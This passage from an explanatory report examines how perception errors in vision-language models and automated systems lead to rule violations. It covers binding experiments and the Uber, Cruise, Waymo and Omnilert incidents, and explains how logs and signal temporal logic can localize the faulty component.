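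A different alteration worked in layers 5 to 15, where the model matches the word "square" in the sentence to the right part of the image and adds that part's location to the word's representation. The researchers swapped the position information in the values of the two shapes, so that the word "square" received the circle's location. This also shifted the model's answers towards the circle's colour, although the picture and the question were unchanged. Together, the two experiments suggest that the model uses the word to find a location and then uses the location to find the colour.

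Misbinding becomes more likely when the position IDs are weak. With nine shapes that all differed in colour and form, the model completed the caption correctly 99 per cent of the time, but only 89 per cent when the shapes shared colours and forms. With 16 shapes, the figures were 79 and 59 per cent. Position IDs tended to be weaker when shapes shared features. When the researchers replaced the model's vector at layer 18 with an average from the easier pictures with the same target position, accuracy rose from 89 to 94 per cent with nine shapes and from 59 to 70 per cent with 16, closing about half the gap in each case. Weak position IDs therefore cause a good part of these errors, though the experiment doesn't explain why similar objects weaken them.

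A street scene with two men in grey coats has the same kind of overlap, so a model might attach one man's action to the other. But these experiments used one model and coloured shapes that perform no actions. A position ID can connect a raised arm to the man on the left. To report who is pulling, the model also has to compare his posture with what is happening at the dog's position. The researchers did not study that step.

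### Binding by order or by content

The language model inside a VLM usually begins as a text-only model, and training on images can change how it connects pieces of information. In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on text puzzles. For example, given a red circle and a green triangle, and told that the circle is item A and the triangle is item B, the model had to name the red item. It solved every puzzle with up to eight shapes, the most it had seen in training, but averaged 37.2 per cent on longer ones.

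The researchers then continued the training with pictures of the shapes in place of the written descriptions, and later mixed the text puzzles back in. Accuracy on the longer text puzzles rose to 69.5 per cent, although the model had never trained on more than eight shapes. One possible reason is that a picture takes up many tokens, which accustoms the model to longer inputs. To test this, they padded the text puzzles with meaningless tokens. The padding alone raised accuracy to 57.5 per cent, so longer inputs explain only part of the gain.

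To see what had changed, Buzeta and colleagues ran pairs of puzzles in which the same item stood at different places in the list, and copied internal vectors from one run into the other. The text-only model almost always retrieved an item by its place in the list, such as "the second one", which they call a positional strategy. After training on images, the model mostly retrieved it by matching the content, which they call a symbolic strategy. Place in a list doesn't reliably identify an object in a picture, because the object can appear anywhere. The researchers report a similar shift between published Qwen language models and their VLM versions. The trained model's strategy also depended on the image encoder and the random starting values.

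This is compatible with the work on position IDs, but the two papers use the same terms differently. Assouel and colleagues use "symbolic" for markers that are independent of content, and "position" for places in an image. Buzeta and colleagues use "symbolic" for matching by content, and "position" for places in a sequence of tokens. A VLM could match the word "square" to the image by content and then use the square's location to retrieve its colour.

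A model that relies on order of mention might treat whoever a sentence mentions first as the agent, which would fit the trouble some models have with passive sentences in the ROLECUE test. This is a guess, because Buzeta and colleagues tested neither actions nor passive sentences. Their result is evidence, though, that adding vision to a language model does not always make it worse at handling text.

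### Position, size and surroundings

Even recognizing a single object can depend on its position in the picture. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations*, tested 21 models with V2R-Bench, a set of 428,000 images that vary an object's position, size, orientation and background. One basic task is to identify an object from 90 categories, and another is to identify which of eight directions an arrow points in.

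When the position varied, OpenAI's GPT-4o identified 31.5 per cent of the objects and 78.2 per cent of the arrow directions. Qwen2-VL-7B identified 5.9 and 40.2 per cent, while guessing would give about 1 and 12.5 per cent. The models were more accurate near the edges of the picture than in the centre, which is surprising because photographers usually put the subject in the middle. Accuracy also fell steadily as objects became smaller, then levelled off at a minimum. A person far down the street may appear in a robot's camera below the size at which accuracy reaches that minimum.

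The background also influenced the answers. In one example, a model described a fish against a blue sky as a flying bird. But the evidence for this effect is weaker than for position and size, because the table of published accuracies may contain an error. For 13 of the 21 models, the accuracies for changes of background and changes of orientation are identical to one decimal place on both tasks.

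V2R-Bench also has a consistency score, which is one minus the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across the variations. Readers need the accuracy as well to interpret this score, because a model that fails to recognise an object in every position gets a perfect 1.

To find the component responsible, Fan and colleagues compared the image features before and after the merger, and tested the language model separately by giving it the scene as a grid of text. They concluded that the main weakness is in how the merger aligns image features with the language model's vocabulary, and that errors accumulate from one component to the next. After training on synthetic data, they also concluded that the fault is in the architecture and not in a lack of data. That conclusion is rather strong, since the experiment can rule out only the training data they tried as a remedy.

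### When the language model overrides the picture

A model can also have the right information and still give the wrong answer. In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) studied this with pictures of absurd scenes, such as a wolf howling at the sun. GPT-4o wrote the beginning of a sentence for each picture, such as "The wolf is howling at the". Given only this text, LLaVA-NeXT-7B gave "moon" a probability of 78 per cent. With the picture added, "moon" fell to 17 per cent and "sun" overtook it at 26 per cent.

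The picture won in most cases. Over more than 430 examples, LLaVA-NeXT preferred the commonsense word to the one that matched the picture only 27 per cent of the time, and Gemma-3-12B did so 24 per cent of the time. (A later part of the paper gives 18 per cent for Gemma.)

The researchers then identified the 20 attention heads in each model that most favoured the commonsense word and the 20 that most favoured the word from the picture. Both groups were concentrated in the last layers. These 40 heads are about 4 per cent of the total in LLaVA-NeXT. When the researchers reduced the picture heads' attention to the image and increased the commonsense heads' attention to the text, LLaVA-NeXT's preference for commonsense words rose from 27 to 74 per cent, and Gemma's rose to 83 per cent. Applying the same change to 100 random heads made little difference.

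The picture was the same throughout, so the conflict between picture and expectation must be settled at least partly inside the language model. The heads that favour the picture also seem to have a special function, because suppressing their attention to the image did not change accuracy on simple yes-or-no questions about objects.

The opposite adjustment, strengthening the picture's influence, is more relevant to repairing errors. It reduced LLaVA-NeXT's commonsense answers from 27 to 16 per cent of the examples, a drop of about two fifths. In the remaining 16 per cent, the visual evidence may never have reached the last layers, or the adjustment may have been too weak.

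Gemma-3-12B followed the picture in about three quarters of the examples here, but it chose the right sentence for only 36 per cent of the reversed-role pictures in CAIT when it had to reply with a letter. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ in format. Still, if expectation were equally strong in both, the gap would suggest that evidence about roles reaches the language model in a weaker form than evidence about objects. The sun is visible in a small part of the image, whereas the direction of an action depends on how two bodies are positioned.

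### Is the fault in perception or in the decision?

Ling and colleagues claim that VLMs already capture the relevant evidence in odd scenes, and that the language model then produces an answer that contradicts it. If so, a better vision encoder would do little to reduce role errors.

Ling and colleagues base their first argument on repeated sampling. They took multiple-choice questions from CDH-Bench, a test with unusual numbers, relations and attributes, and had three models answer each question eight times with some randomness. The share of questions with at least one correct answer was 15 to 22 points higher with eight tries than with one. The share of questions where every try gave the commonsense answer fell by 14 to 18 points. They conclude that the correct evidence is available to the models but suppressed.

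A correct answer in eight tries is weak evidence of perception. With four options, a program that guesses without the picture gives at least one correct answer with a probability of

1 − (3/4)⁸ ≈ 0.90

The success rate of a model that was simply guessing would rise by 65 points, from 25 to 90 per cent. The three models improved much less, so they were not simply guessing, but a mixture of perception and chance can produce exactly the reported pattern.

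Suppose a model always gets half of the pictures right and has no useful visual information about the other half. On that difficult half, it picks the commonsense option 94 per cent of the time and the right one, by chance, 6 per cent of the time. With one try, it succeeds on 53 per cent of all pictures. With eight tries, it gets at least one right answer on 39 per cent of the difficult half, because 1 − 0.94⁸ ≈ 0.39. Its overall success rate therefore rises by 16.5 points to 69.5 per cent, and the share of pictures with only commonsense answers falls by the same amount. Both changes are within the reported ranges, even though the model has no useful visual information about the difficult half.

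CDH-Bench pairs its odd pictures with ordinary ones, which could serve as a control and would help to decide between the two explanations. The researchers could sample eight answers for each picture. If a model says a chair is floating about as often when it is on the floor as when it is in the air, its occasional correct answers are luck. If it says so only when the chair is in the air, the visual evidence must be having some effect.

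The floating chair is one of their own examples. About one answer in eight was correct, whereas guessing would get two in eight right on average. The reasoning behind the correct answer is better evidence than the letter chosen, because it described the legs as touching neither the rug nor the floor. The other answers described a chair standing firmly on the rug.

The second argument is that the mistakes mostly follow common sense. Qwen3-VL-8B's most likely answer was wrong on 132 of 285 questions, and in 109 of those cases it was the commonsense option. If the errors had been spread evenly over the three wrong options, only 44 would have fallen on the commonsense one. This shows a strong preference for what is usual, but a model that could not make out the picture would also favour the usual answer.

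The researchers then repeated the 132 questions that the model had answered incorrectly, using a prompt that asked it to describe the relevant detail first. This corrected 35 answers, or 27 per cent. In those cases the model probably had access to the evidence, although some corrections may be due to chance. The researchers didn't repeat the questions that the model had answered correctly, so it is unknown how many of those answers the new prompt would have made wrong.

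A correct description shows that the information reached the language model. A false one, such as that of the chair on the rug, is harder to interpret, because it may mean either that the information did not reach the language model or that the model produced a likely description without using the image tokens. In the CAIT descriptions, Qwen3-VL-8B usually gave the right roles, but Gemma-3-12B often did not. It is therefore doubtful that only the final decision goes wrong in models like Gemma, since the error already appears when the model describes the scene, before it has to choose between two sentences.

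The strongest evidence for Ling and colleagues' explanation comes from TACT, the text-only training method mentioned earlier. The researchers start with ordinary facts, such as that strawberries are red, and ask Qwen3-VL-8B about each one 30 times without an image. If it gives the usual answer at least 24 times, another model proposes an unusual alternative, and the researchers keep only alternatives that Qwen3-VL-8B gave at most six times. For relations, they swap the participants. They then write a prompt that replaces the image with a written description of the resulting scene, followed by a question about that scene.

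Training uses only questions that the model initially gets wrong. In the first stage, the model learns from written reasoning that follows the description. In the second, it learns to prefer such reasoning to its own attempts that ended in the commonsense answer. Training updates a small set of parameters added to the language model and leaves the vision encoder and the merger unchanged.

Training raised the CAIT score from 70.5 to 87.5 per cent, a net gain of 68 pictures. The untrained Qwen3-VL-32B, which is four times as large, scored 79.0 per cent. The vision encoder and merger produced the same visual tokens before and after training, so the improvement must come from how the language model used them.

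As with the other training results on CAIT, some of the gain could come from the model learning to prefer the stranger answer. The training text included 1,983 items with reversed roles, including animals that control people and prey that chases predators, and CAIT contains the same types of scene. The researchers removed the test's particular participants from the training data, but the pattern of reversed roles remained. However, the model's accuracy on ordinary pictures hardly changed, going from 94.2 to 94.0 per cent on the ordinary half of CDH-Bench and from 91.6 to 91.9 per cent on that of VLind-Bench, a similar test. Neither test focuses on roles, so the model could still be biased towards the stranger answer in ordinary scenes that involve them.

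If the gain is genuine, it shows that the visual tokens contained enough information about roles in many of the pictures the model had got wrong, but not that the model had already identified the roles and then rejected them. Assouel and colleagues found that Qwen2-VL-7B connects features to objects inside its language model, in layers that training on text can change. TACT may therefore have improved that step as well as the final choice. The 50 CAIT pictures that the trained model still gets wrong could involve a failure in any of the three components.

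## How does a perception error lead a system to break a rule?

A robot can apply a rule about people only to things that its perception component reports as people. Suppose a hospital robot must stay 2.0 metres from people and 0.5 metres from animals. A woman is crouching in a corridor to tie her shoe. The robot measures her distance correctly but labels her "dog", and passes her at 0.8 metres. Its safety margin is the distance minus the minimum for that label:

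margin according to the percept = 0.8 − 0.5 = +0.3 m

margin in the world = 0.8 − 2.0 = −1.2 m

The program that checks the rule works correctly, but with the wrong label it calculates 0.3 metres to spare when the system is actually 1.2 metres too close. The label accounts for the entire 1.5-metre difference. With the right label, the distance sensor would have to read 2.3 metres instead of 0.8 to produce the same false result.

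A rule can be kept or broken in the percept, and kept or broken in the world, which gives four combinations.

| | Kept according to the percept | Broken according to the percept |
|---|---|---|
| Kept in the world | The robot passes a dog at 0.8 m and labels it "dog". | The robot passes a dog at 0.8 m and labels it "person". |
| Broken in the world | The robot passes the woman at 0.8 m and labels her "dog". | The woman, correctly labelled, steps to within 1.6 m of the robot. |

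When the robot correctly perceives that the woman is too close, it can back away. When it labels a dog "person", it stops or makes a detour for no reason. A robot that does this all day is useless, so its designers will want to make it less sensitive. When it labels the woman "dog", its software gives it no reason to react.

Designers can make a robot pass fewer people too closely if they accept more detours around dogs. The classifier gave the hooded man in the first section probabilities of 0.61 for "dog" and 0.37 for "person". A robot that uses only the top label ignores the 0.37, but it could instead keep 2.0 metres away whenever the probability of "person" is above 0.05. This threshold doesn't help a person to whom the classifier gives a "person" probability of 0.01.

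A role error can lead the robot to break a rule even if every label and distance is right. Suppose the robot must call a nurse when a visitor pushes a patient. If its vision system reverses the roles, the robot reports a patient pushing a visitor and doesn't call a nurse. The real accidents described below involved other kinds of error.

### The same drives with true and learned perception

A simulator can show how much of the danger comes from perception, because it contains the true position of everything. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, describe a driving system as a loop:

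next state = f(state, g(h(state, environment)))

Here h is the perception component, which turns the state into a percept. The controller g receives only this percept and turns it into steering, throttle and brake commands, and f is the physics that moves the car. A wrong percept also changes where the car will be at the next step, so errors can build up.

A simulated car had to follow another car without hitting it or leaving its lane. The tests combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering programs into 54 scenarios. When the simulator supplied the true distances and angles, the car completed all 54 safely. When two neural networks estimated them from camera images, it left its lane or hit the other car in 45. The roads, weather and steering programs were the same, so the learned perception must have caused the failures.

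The only safe runs were the nine in clear weather. The researchers chose the other five weather conditions, with varying amounts of fog and rain, because they were extreme, so 45 out of 54 is not an accident rate for ordinary driving. The errors were missed cars and wrong distances or lane positions, not people mistaken for something else.

Miao and colleagues then added a correction step between perception and control. They had driven the simulated car for three hours in 20 kinds of weather and collected about 5,000 pairs of percept and true state. They used these pairs to train a network that takes a percept and produces a set of states that could have produced it. The controller acts on the most dangerous state in the set. For example, if the estimated gap is 20 metres and the network's set runs from 14 to 23 metres, the car brakes as if the gap were 14.

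This made 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios safe, and the corrected runs took only 2.8 per cent longer on average. In the other 12, the set did not always include the true state. On test data, the set included the true state for 91.2 per cent of percepts.

The correction's success depended strongly on the steering program. Each program had failed in all 15 of its bad-weather scenarios. With the correction, one completed all 15 safely, another 12 and the third 6. All three had been safe with true perception, so a test with perfect inputs would have shown no difference between them.

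The hospital robot could use the same idea by treating a "dog" as a person when its classifier is uncertain. But it would need examples of people the classifier had labelled "dog", ideally including people who were crouching.

### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving at about 72 kilometres per hour (45 mph), with a human operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the car's percepts from its log. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

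| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
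| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around the object |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Detects an emergency and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |

The car detected Herzberg more than five seconds before it hit her, but it never labelled her a pedestrian. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, none of the paths it predicted for her crossed its own. So until then, according to its perception of the scene, the car was following the rule against driving into someone's path.

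The software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and a "goal" that depended on its label. An object labelled "vehicle" or "bicycle" in a traffic lane normally got the goal of travelling along that lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, and the software treated it as stationary.

Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's previous positions, which caused more harm than any single wrong label. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers about six metres in the 4.4 seconds between the first detection and the emergency, far enough to show that she is crossing. But the software needed at least two positions to calculate a direction, and after each new label it had only one. Once a vehicle or bicycle label lasted long enough to build up some history, the software predicted movement along the lane because that was the goal it assigned to those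 objects.

Even the correct label might not have been enough. The software gave pedestrians an explicit goal only when they were near a crosswalk. For other pedestrians, it could at most make a prediction based on their speed and direction, which required it to keep detecting them and labelling them as pedestrians. A brief "pedestrian" label between "vehicle" and "bicycle" would have erased the object's history, as any change of label did.

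How early did the prediction have to be right? Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, use a formula for a comfortable stop, in which s is the speed in kilometres per hour, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction of the road:

stopping distance in metres = s × r / 3.6 + s² / (250 × f)

At 72 kilometres per hour, with a reaction time of one second and a typical dry-road friction coefficient of 0.75, the stopping distance is 20 + 28 = 48 metres. The car covered that distance in 2.4 seconds. At 2.5 seconds before impact, the software still classified Herzberg as a bicycle and predicted that it would continue along the next lane. It placed her fully in the car's path only 1.2 seconds before impact. On a wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.25, the stopping distance would have been 103 metres, or 5.1 seconds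 of driving, which is almost as long as the time between the first detection and the impact.

Harder braking could still have helped 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber's design prevented it. The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required a deceleration of more than 7 metres per second squared, or a rate of change in deceleration of more than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, unless the operator took over sooner. It did not alert the operator when this delay began. Uber told the investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms could have made the car brake or swerve violently when it didn't need to.

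After that second, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow gradually, rather than braking hard to lessen the impact. Removing the delay alone wouldn't have changed much. With deceleration increasing at 5 metres per second cubed, the brakes would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach the permitted maximum, and the car had 1.2 seconds left.

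Uber's modified Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which was off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Volvo's system started braking 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided the collision in 17 of them, because the slower car gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, the impact speed fell below 16 kilometres per hour (10 mph). The simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally, so it probably overstates the system's performance. It still suggests that late recognition need not have been fatal.

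### The operator as the last safeguard

Uber relied on the operator to correct the software's mistakes. She looked down at the bottom of the centre console 23 times in the three minutes before the crash, and her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. Her last look down began six seconds before impact and lasted about five seconds. She turned the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

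The operator would probably have had enough time to react if she had been watching the road. When police repeated the scene at night with an officer in dark clothes, the driver could see the officer from 637 feet (194 metres), nearly ten seconds away at the car's speed in the crash. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the software as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors.

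That finding makes sense even though many things went wrong in the software. Uber was testing unfinished software and expected it to make mistakes, so catching those mistakes mattered most. Fortune (2019) reports that less than five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car to one. Operators also find it harder to stay attentive when the software drives well for long stretches, a problem the NTSB calls automation complacency.

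After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it keeps an object's history when the object's label changes, and brakes as hard as permitted even if that can't prevent a collision. Fortune also reports Uber's claim that the new software would have identified Herzberg correctly and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because Uber made the changes with this crash in mind.

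### A collision in the wrong category

A system can also misclassify an event. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street, and the impact threw her in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Then it started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), at up to 7.7 mph (12 kilometres per hour).

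Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. In its analysis, which Cruise published in January 2024, Exponent found that the software had classified the collision as a side impact. The software was designed to pull over after a side impact so that the car wouldn't block traffic. Although pulling over is reasonable after another car has scraped a door, it is dangerous when someone is lying under the car.

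Exponent found that her feet and lower legs remained visible to a camera on the car's left side from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but didn't classify or track them. So when it triggered the pullover, it had registered a side impact but no person in the way.

Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) that a robotaxi needs an accurate model of the scene after a collision, when people may be in places and positions that are rare in normal driving. A classifier trained mostly on standing or walking pedestrians is likely to do badly on a pair of legs sticking out from under a car.

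Better recognition is one remedy, but a different rule can also help. A car that stays where it is after any collision with a possible pedestrian doesn't need to locate that person afterwards, though it will sometimes block a lane unnecessarily. In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 cars to make them remain stationary after a collision like this one.

### Waymo's closed lanes

It is often hard to tell whether a car failed to recognise something or recognised it and made a bad decision. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, recalled 3,871 vehicles in June 2026 because they could drive into freeway construction zones at speed. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the US road safety regulator NHTSA, attributes this to the software putting too much weight on avoiding other hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both.

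The incidents in the filing support both explanations. On 11 and 19 April, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs marking a closed freeway ramp, and Waymo writes that the cars did not recognise the signs. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. For these, Waymo repeats the "and/or" and does not say which cause applied to each car. Waymo left blank the form's separate field for describing the cause.

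The two faults can be hard to separate even for engineers who have all the data. Suppose the software gives each possible path a penalty and chooses the path with the lowest. Driving through a construction zone costs 100 points, and braking hard in front of a fast truck costs 40. If the software is only 30 per cent sure that the cones close the lane, it might multiply 100 by 0.3 and give that path 30 points. The car then drives through the cones. It would have braked if recognition had been better, because at 50 per cent the penalty would be 50. It would also have braked with different priorities, because a penalty of 150 for construction zones, multiplied by 0.3, gives 45. Neither change is more obviously the right one. (These numbers are invented, and Waymo's software may work differently.)

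Waymo wrote in its 2 July amendment to the filing that the new software recognises construction zones better and gives them more weight against other hazards. The cars also slow down when they detect that they may be in such a zone, which helps when recognition comes late. All vehicles that could drive without a human had the new software by 29 June.

The problem returned in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. In another case, a car briefly drove onto the shoulder to overtake police vehicles that were deliberately slowing the traffic behind them. California barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company stopped driving on freeways nationwide. It then recalled 4,488 vehicles, and its only remedy so far is keeping them off freeways.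 Waymo says nobody was hurt in the closed-lane incidents.

This shows that the June update did not cover every way of closing a lane. A row of slow police cars closes a road as effectively as cones do, but looks nothing like them. The incidents don't prove that the update failed, since their number depends on how far the cars drove and how many closed lanes they met.

### When the car obeys and then moves off

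Waymo's other recall in November 2026 concerned intersections where police officers or other emergency workers direct traffic. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that it followed a collision in which the car had obeyed an officer who was then temporarily hidden from view. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a less reliable source, gives more detail from the filing. On 8 May, the car stopped when an officer signalled it to, but passing traffic then blocked its view of the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

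If that account is right, the car classified the officer and the signal correctly and responded as it should have, but then treated the order as cancelled when the officer was out of sight. This was a perception fault if the perception component should have kept reporting the officer behind the traffic and didn't. If it did report the officer and the planning component ignored the report, perception worked correctly. The published accounts don't show which happened, but a better image classifier would not have prevented the collision in either case. Waymo completed the update for this problem on 6 November, before it filed the recall. Uber's software had a related weakness in 2018, when it discarded its record of Herzberg's earlier movements each time her label changed.

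Two earlier Waymo recalls are clearer examples of cars recognizing a situation and then taking the wrong action. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a defect in which cars on faster roads might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane they might be unable to cross. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus, or were about to, and then drove on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out.

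These cars were like the hospital robot with the right label but the wrong minimum distance. If the software checked the rule against what the car perceived, the car's records might show the violation. That should make such faults easier to find than a person labelled "dog", though not necessarily easier to repair. The Straits Times reports that NHTSA is investigating whether Waymo's school bus update worked, because most of the violations in its inquiry happened after Waymo said it had installed the update.

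### The crisp packet in Baltimore County

A system can also do harm by detecting something that isn't there. On 20 October 2025, a 16-year-old student was sitting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, with an empty crisp packet. Omnilert software, which searches the school's camera images for guns, raised an alert. Police arrived with weapons drawn, handcuffed the boy and searched him, but found no gun.

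The system wrongly detected a violation of the rule against guns at school. The usual safeguard against such false alarms is to have a person check the image before anyone acts. In a letter to families, the principal explained that the school district's security staff had done this, confirmed that there was no weapon, and cancelled the alert. The principal did not realise the alert had been cancelled and reported the matter to the school's police officer, who called for support.

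The reviewers therefore made the right decision, but it had no effect on the police response. Omnilert said that its system had "functioned as intended", because its purpose was to pass a possible threat to people for a quick check. That describes the software's task fairly, but the check can't prevent a mistaken police response if an alert can reach the police without passing it.

Guns at school are rare, so reviewers will have to reject most alerts, just as a remote reserve would get many false warnings of poachers. A district could require reviewers to confirm an alert before anyone calls the police, which would prevent most needless call-outs but delay the police by some seconds when a gun is real. It could also send the police at once and have reviewers call them off if the alert is false, but then the officers have to get the cancellation before they reach the student.

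## How can logs show which component caused the violation?

Suppose someone complains that the hospital robot came too close to a woman in a corridor. It passed her at 0.8 metres when the rule required 2.0. The vision system may have mislabelled her, the planner may have chosen a bad path, or the wheels may not have followed the planned path. These faults look the same to a bystander, so engineers need the robot's log to tell them apart.

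### What the recording must contain

| Record | What nobody can establish without it |
|---|---|
| Raw camera images and distance readings | What was really in front of the robot |
| Labels with their scores | Whether "person" came a close second or was never a candidate |
| Object tracks, which link detections of the same thing over time | Whether the software kept or lost the object's earlier movements |
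| Planner inputs | Whether the planner received the current label, an old one or none |
| Rule checks, with the distance required | Whether the software applied 2.0 metres, 0.5 metres or no rule at all |
| Commands and measured movement | Whether the robot followed the planned path |
| Versions of the software, model and settings | Whether a replay runs the same system |

A camera that takes ten colour pictures a second at 1,920 by 1,080 pixels produces about 3.7 gigabytes a minute before compression, so engineers may want to discard the raw images. They can compromise by saving images only around certain events. If the trigger had been a broken distance rule, the robot would have saved nothing in this case, because its software calculated that it had 0.3 metres to spare. A trigger that ignores the label, such as any object coming within 2.0 metres, would have saved the pictures of the woman.

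When replaying an accident, the settings matter as much as the program. In *ROCAS*, Feng, Ye and colleagues (2024) count more than 1,100 settings in Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. Changing a single setting can cause or prevent an accident, so a replay that uses the old program with new settings may not reproduce what happened.

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require providers to design high-risk AI systems that log events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment of July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. UN rules for automated vehicles are more specific. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully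 autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted a regulation for driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks such rules, gives its number as 185. Vehicles must have a data storage system that makes safety-relevant data available for oversight, UN News (2026) reports. A working document that GlobalAutoRegs summarises lists time-stamped events, such as switching automated driving on or off, and continuous data on movement and sensors around a collision. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that a proposal during drafting required images from 7 seconds before such an event to 7 seconds after. Negotiators changed the recording requirements again before adoption, so the final details may differ. In March 2026 they were still discussing near misses, so a vehicle that passes someone too closely without touching them may not have to keep any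 images.

### Finding the seconds when the rule was broken

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a notation for rules about quantities that change over time. The robot must keep its distance throughout, so STL takes the smallest margin in the recording, where d(t) is the distance at time t and r(t) is the distance required:

margin = smallest value over time of [ d(t) − r(t) ]

Researchers call this number the robustness of the rule, and a negative value means that the robot broke it.

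| Time (s) | Distance (m) | Margin for a person (m) | Margin for a dog (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | +1.0 | +2.5 |
| 1 | 2.2 | +0.2 | +1.7 |
| 2 | 1.4 | −0.6 | +0.9 |
| 3 | 0.8 | −1.2 | +0.3 |
| 4 | 1.4 | −0.6 | +0.9 |
| 5 | 2.2 | +0.2 | +1.7 |

The margin for the recording is −1.2 metres if the object is a person and +0.3 metres if it is a dog. If the distance changes steadily between readings, the robot was too close from 1.25 to 4.75 seconds, a violation lasting 3.5 seconds.

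The logged label "dog" would hide this violation, so the analyst has to take the true category from the camera images.

STL can also express rules that require something to happen. Suppose the robot has to slow to 0.3 metres per second within two seconds of coming too close. The margin is 0.3 minus its lowest speed during those two seconds, because a single slow enough moment satisfies the rule. If the speed falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the margin is +0.1.

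*Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes HINT, a tool that uses STL to trace a failed drive to the faulty code. In HINT, the violation interval is the time during which the margin stays below zero. The cause usually comes earlier, as when the robot chose its path before it came within 2.0 metres of the woman. In HINT's test cases, the visible failure came up to five seconds after the faulty behaviour.

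### Lining up the components

The analyst next puts the outputs of all components on one timeline. In *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing*, Wan, Huai and colleagues (2024) explain that each component of a driving system receives new data at least ten times a second. A test of one or two minutes therefore produces 600 to 1,200 outputs per component, and a single planning message can contain more than a thousand numbers.

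The components run at different times, which can mislead an analyst. Suppose the robot's planner runs at 0.15, 0.65 and 1.15 seconds. The vision system labels the woman "dog" throughout, except between 0.70 and 1.00 seconds, when it labels her "person". Someone who looked only at the labels might conclude that the planner had received the correct label and failed to act on it. The logged planner inputs would show that it received "dog" all three times.

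It also helps to know roughly where in the recording to look. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for analysing logs from Volvo's driverless mining trucks. People often write the incident report after the truck has stopped, and the time they enter can be several minutes late. The system therefore searches the log for the last moment of normal operation and the first error. This wouldn't work for the hospital robot, because its software never registered an error. An analyst would have to search the distance readings instead.

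### Sorting the anomalies

Several things in the log may look wrong, and the earliest or most striking one is not necessarily the cause. HINT distinguishes four kinds of anomaly:

- A source fault is an error that starts in the component itself, such as the label "dog" for a woman.
- A propagated effect is a bad output that follows from a bad input. The planner's path past her at 0.8 metres is reasonable for a dog.
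- A compensatory response is unusual behaviour that reacts to the problem, such as a sharp swerve when a proximity sensor detects something close.
- An incidental anomaly has nothing to do with the violation. The rear camera may have dropped a frame at the same time.

To identify which component caused the violation, HINT checks whether a component's output makes sense given its inputs, and whether it fits what the later components did, the map and the surrounding objects.

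In one real Apollo bug, a car stayed behind a nearly stationary vehicle although there was enough room to overtake. The planner kept the car there because it had received a prediction that the vehicle ahead would move into the car's path, so staying behind was a propagated effect. The prediction was the source because it didn't match the vehicle's actual movement. The prediction component has more than 29,000 lines of code, and the bug was in a filter that wrongly discarded likely paths for nearby vehicles.

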